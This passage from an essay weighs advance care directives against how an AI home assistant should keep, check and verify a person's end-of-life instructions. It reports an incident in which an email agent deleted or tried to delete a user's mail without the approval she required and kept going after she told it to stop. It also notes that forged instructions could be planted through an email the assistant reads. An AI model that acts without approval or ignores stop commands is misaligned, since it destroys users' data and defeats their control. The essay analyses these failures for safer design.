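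Defenders of advance care planning accept some of this. Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling replied to the article, and GeriPal, a podcast that has interviewed people on both sides, found that they agreed on many points. UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint* reports that the reply examines the evidence for planning's value and describes a shared view that planning should prepare people and those close to them to communicate and make decisions. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, which answered an earlier editorial by Morrison, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues shared his disappointment with the research but rejected his conclusion. Part of the dispute is about what counts as planning. McMahan, Hickman and Sudore say in *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know* that different definitions and measurements have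 led to inconsistencies. A trial of a form may test something quite different from a trial of a long family conversation.

Fagerlin and Schneider also prefer naming a person to decide, because that person will know more at the time than the patient could have known beforehand. In two large studies they cite, 71 and 78 percent of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation, instead of having their own preferences followed. Relatives predict patients' choices imperfectly, but these patients seem to have cared more about who decided than about whether the decision matched their preferences.

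This is good advice when there is time to reach the person. If Ana's heart has stopped, her neighbour has to answer almost at once, so the assistant still needs an instruction for the first few minutes. The trials are also weak evidence that such an instruction would fail, because they measured how planning affects care generally and did not test whether a short, specific instruction produces the right response to a sudden collapse.

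### When a machine loses the instruction

An agent built on a language model can lose an instruction while it is working, whereas the wording of a living will stays the same even if a hospital mislays the document. The model can use only a limited amount of text at once, including the user's instructions and the record of what the agent has done since. When the text grows too long, the agent's software may replace older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it.

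Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, reported a case of this kind in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot in which the agent runs commands to clear out old email while she tells it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Yue says the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction.

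That explanation is plausible, but it is her own account of what happened inside the agent. Reports also differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent tried to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* states that it deleted hundreds.

Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting email without approval, but it does not obviously explain why the agent continued after Yue sent three new messages between 6:01 and 6:03 telling it to stop. Perhaps the agent did not process them until it had finished a series of commands. Whatever the reason, a system needs a reliable way to receive new instructions as well as preserve old ones.

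The system would have to retain Ana's sentence through eight months of household events. A summary could omit it, or shorten it to "no ambulances" and leave out the two false alarms that help explain it.

### Stored, stale and forged consent

Designers can guard against this by storing instructions outside the text the model is working with and having ordinary code check them before the agent acts. The code that deletes email could have required Yue's recorded approval before running, whatever the summary contained. This works well for prohibitions, provided the agent cannot bypass the check.

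Enforcing instructions in code is less suitable for an emergency. Code that enforces Ana's original sentence would block the ambulance, just as a fixed rule would in Haryanto's design. A duty to act is also harder to enforce than a prohibition. When an agent tries to delete an email, the attempt can trigger a check. If the assistant does not notice Ana on the floor, it attempts nothing, so the code has nothing to check. A separate fall sensor could start the check, but it can also make mistakes.

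A record can also keep instructions that the person has abandoned. Ana might tell her sister that she would want help in a real emergency but leave her record unchanged. The assistant can ask her to review it after a diagnosis or a false alarm, in addition to the yearly renewal. Asking more often would find more outdated entries, but someone asked too often may start approving everything without reading it.

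The assistant must also know that the instruction came from Ana. A visitor could imitate her voice, or someone with access to her account could change the file. An email the assistant reads could contain a sentence written to look like one of her instructions. A digital signature like the one on a payment mandate can show that somebody used Ana's key to approve this exact text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that Ana was the person who used the key or that she understood what she was approving.

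Ana could die if someone forged a refusal, while a forged permission to call would usually lead only to an unwanted ambulance. The assistant should therefore require stronger proof of a refusal than of its withdrawal. English law likewise makes it harder to refuse life-sustaining treatment than to withdraw the refusal. But easy withdrawal is risky for Ben, because a relative who disagrees with him could cancel his refusal in his name.

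Pressure is harder to detect than forgery, because the person did give the instruction. A relative who is tired of caring for Ana, or who expects to inherit from her, might stand beside her while she approves a refusal, and the log would show only a valid signature. The company could also pressure her by repeating a request until she agrees, or by making a permission easy to give and hard to withdraw. The assistant could ask her again a few days later when she is alone, and a doctor with no stake in her answer could witness the refusal. Both would help, but if Ana depends on the relative for daily care, she may give the same answer in private.
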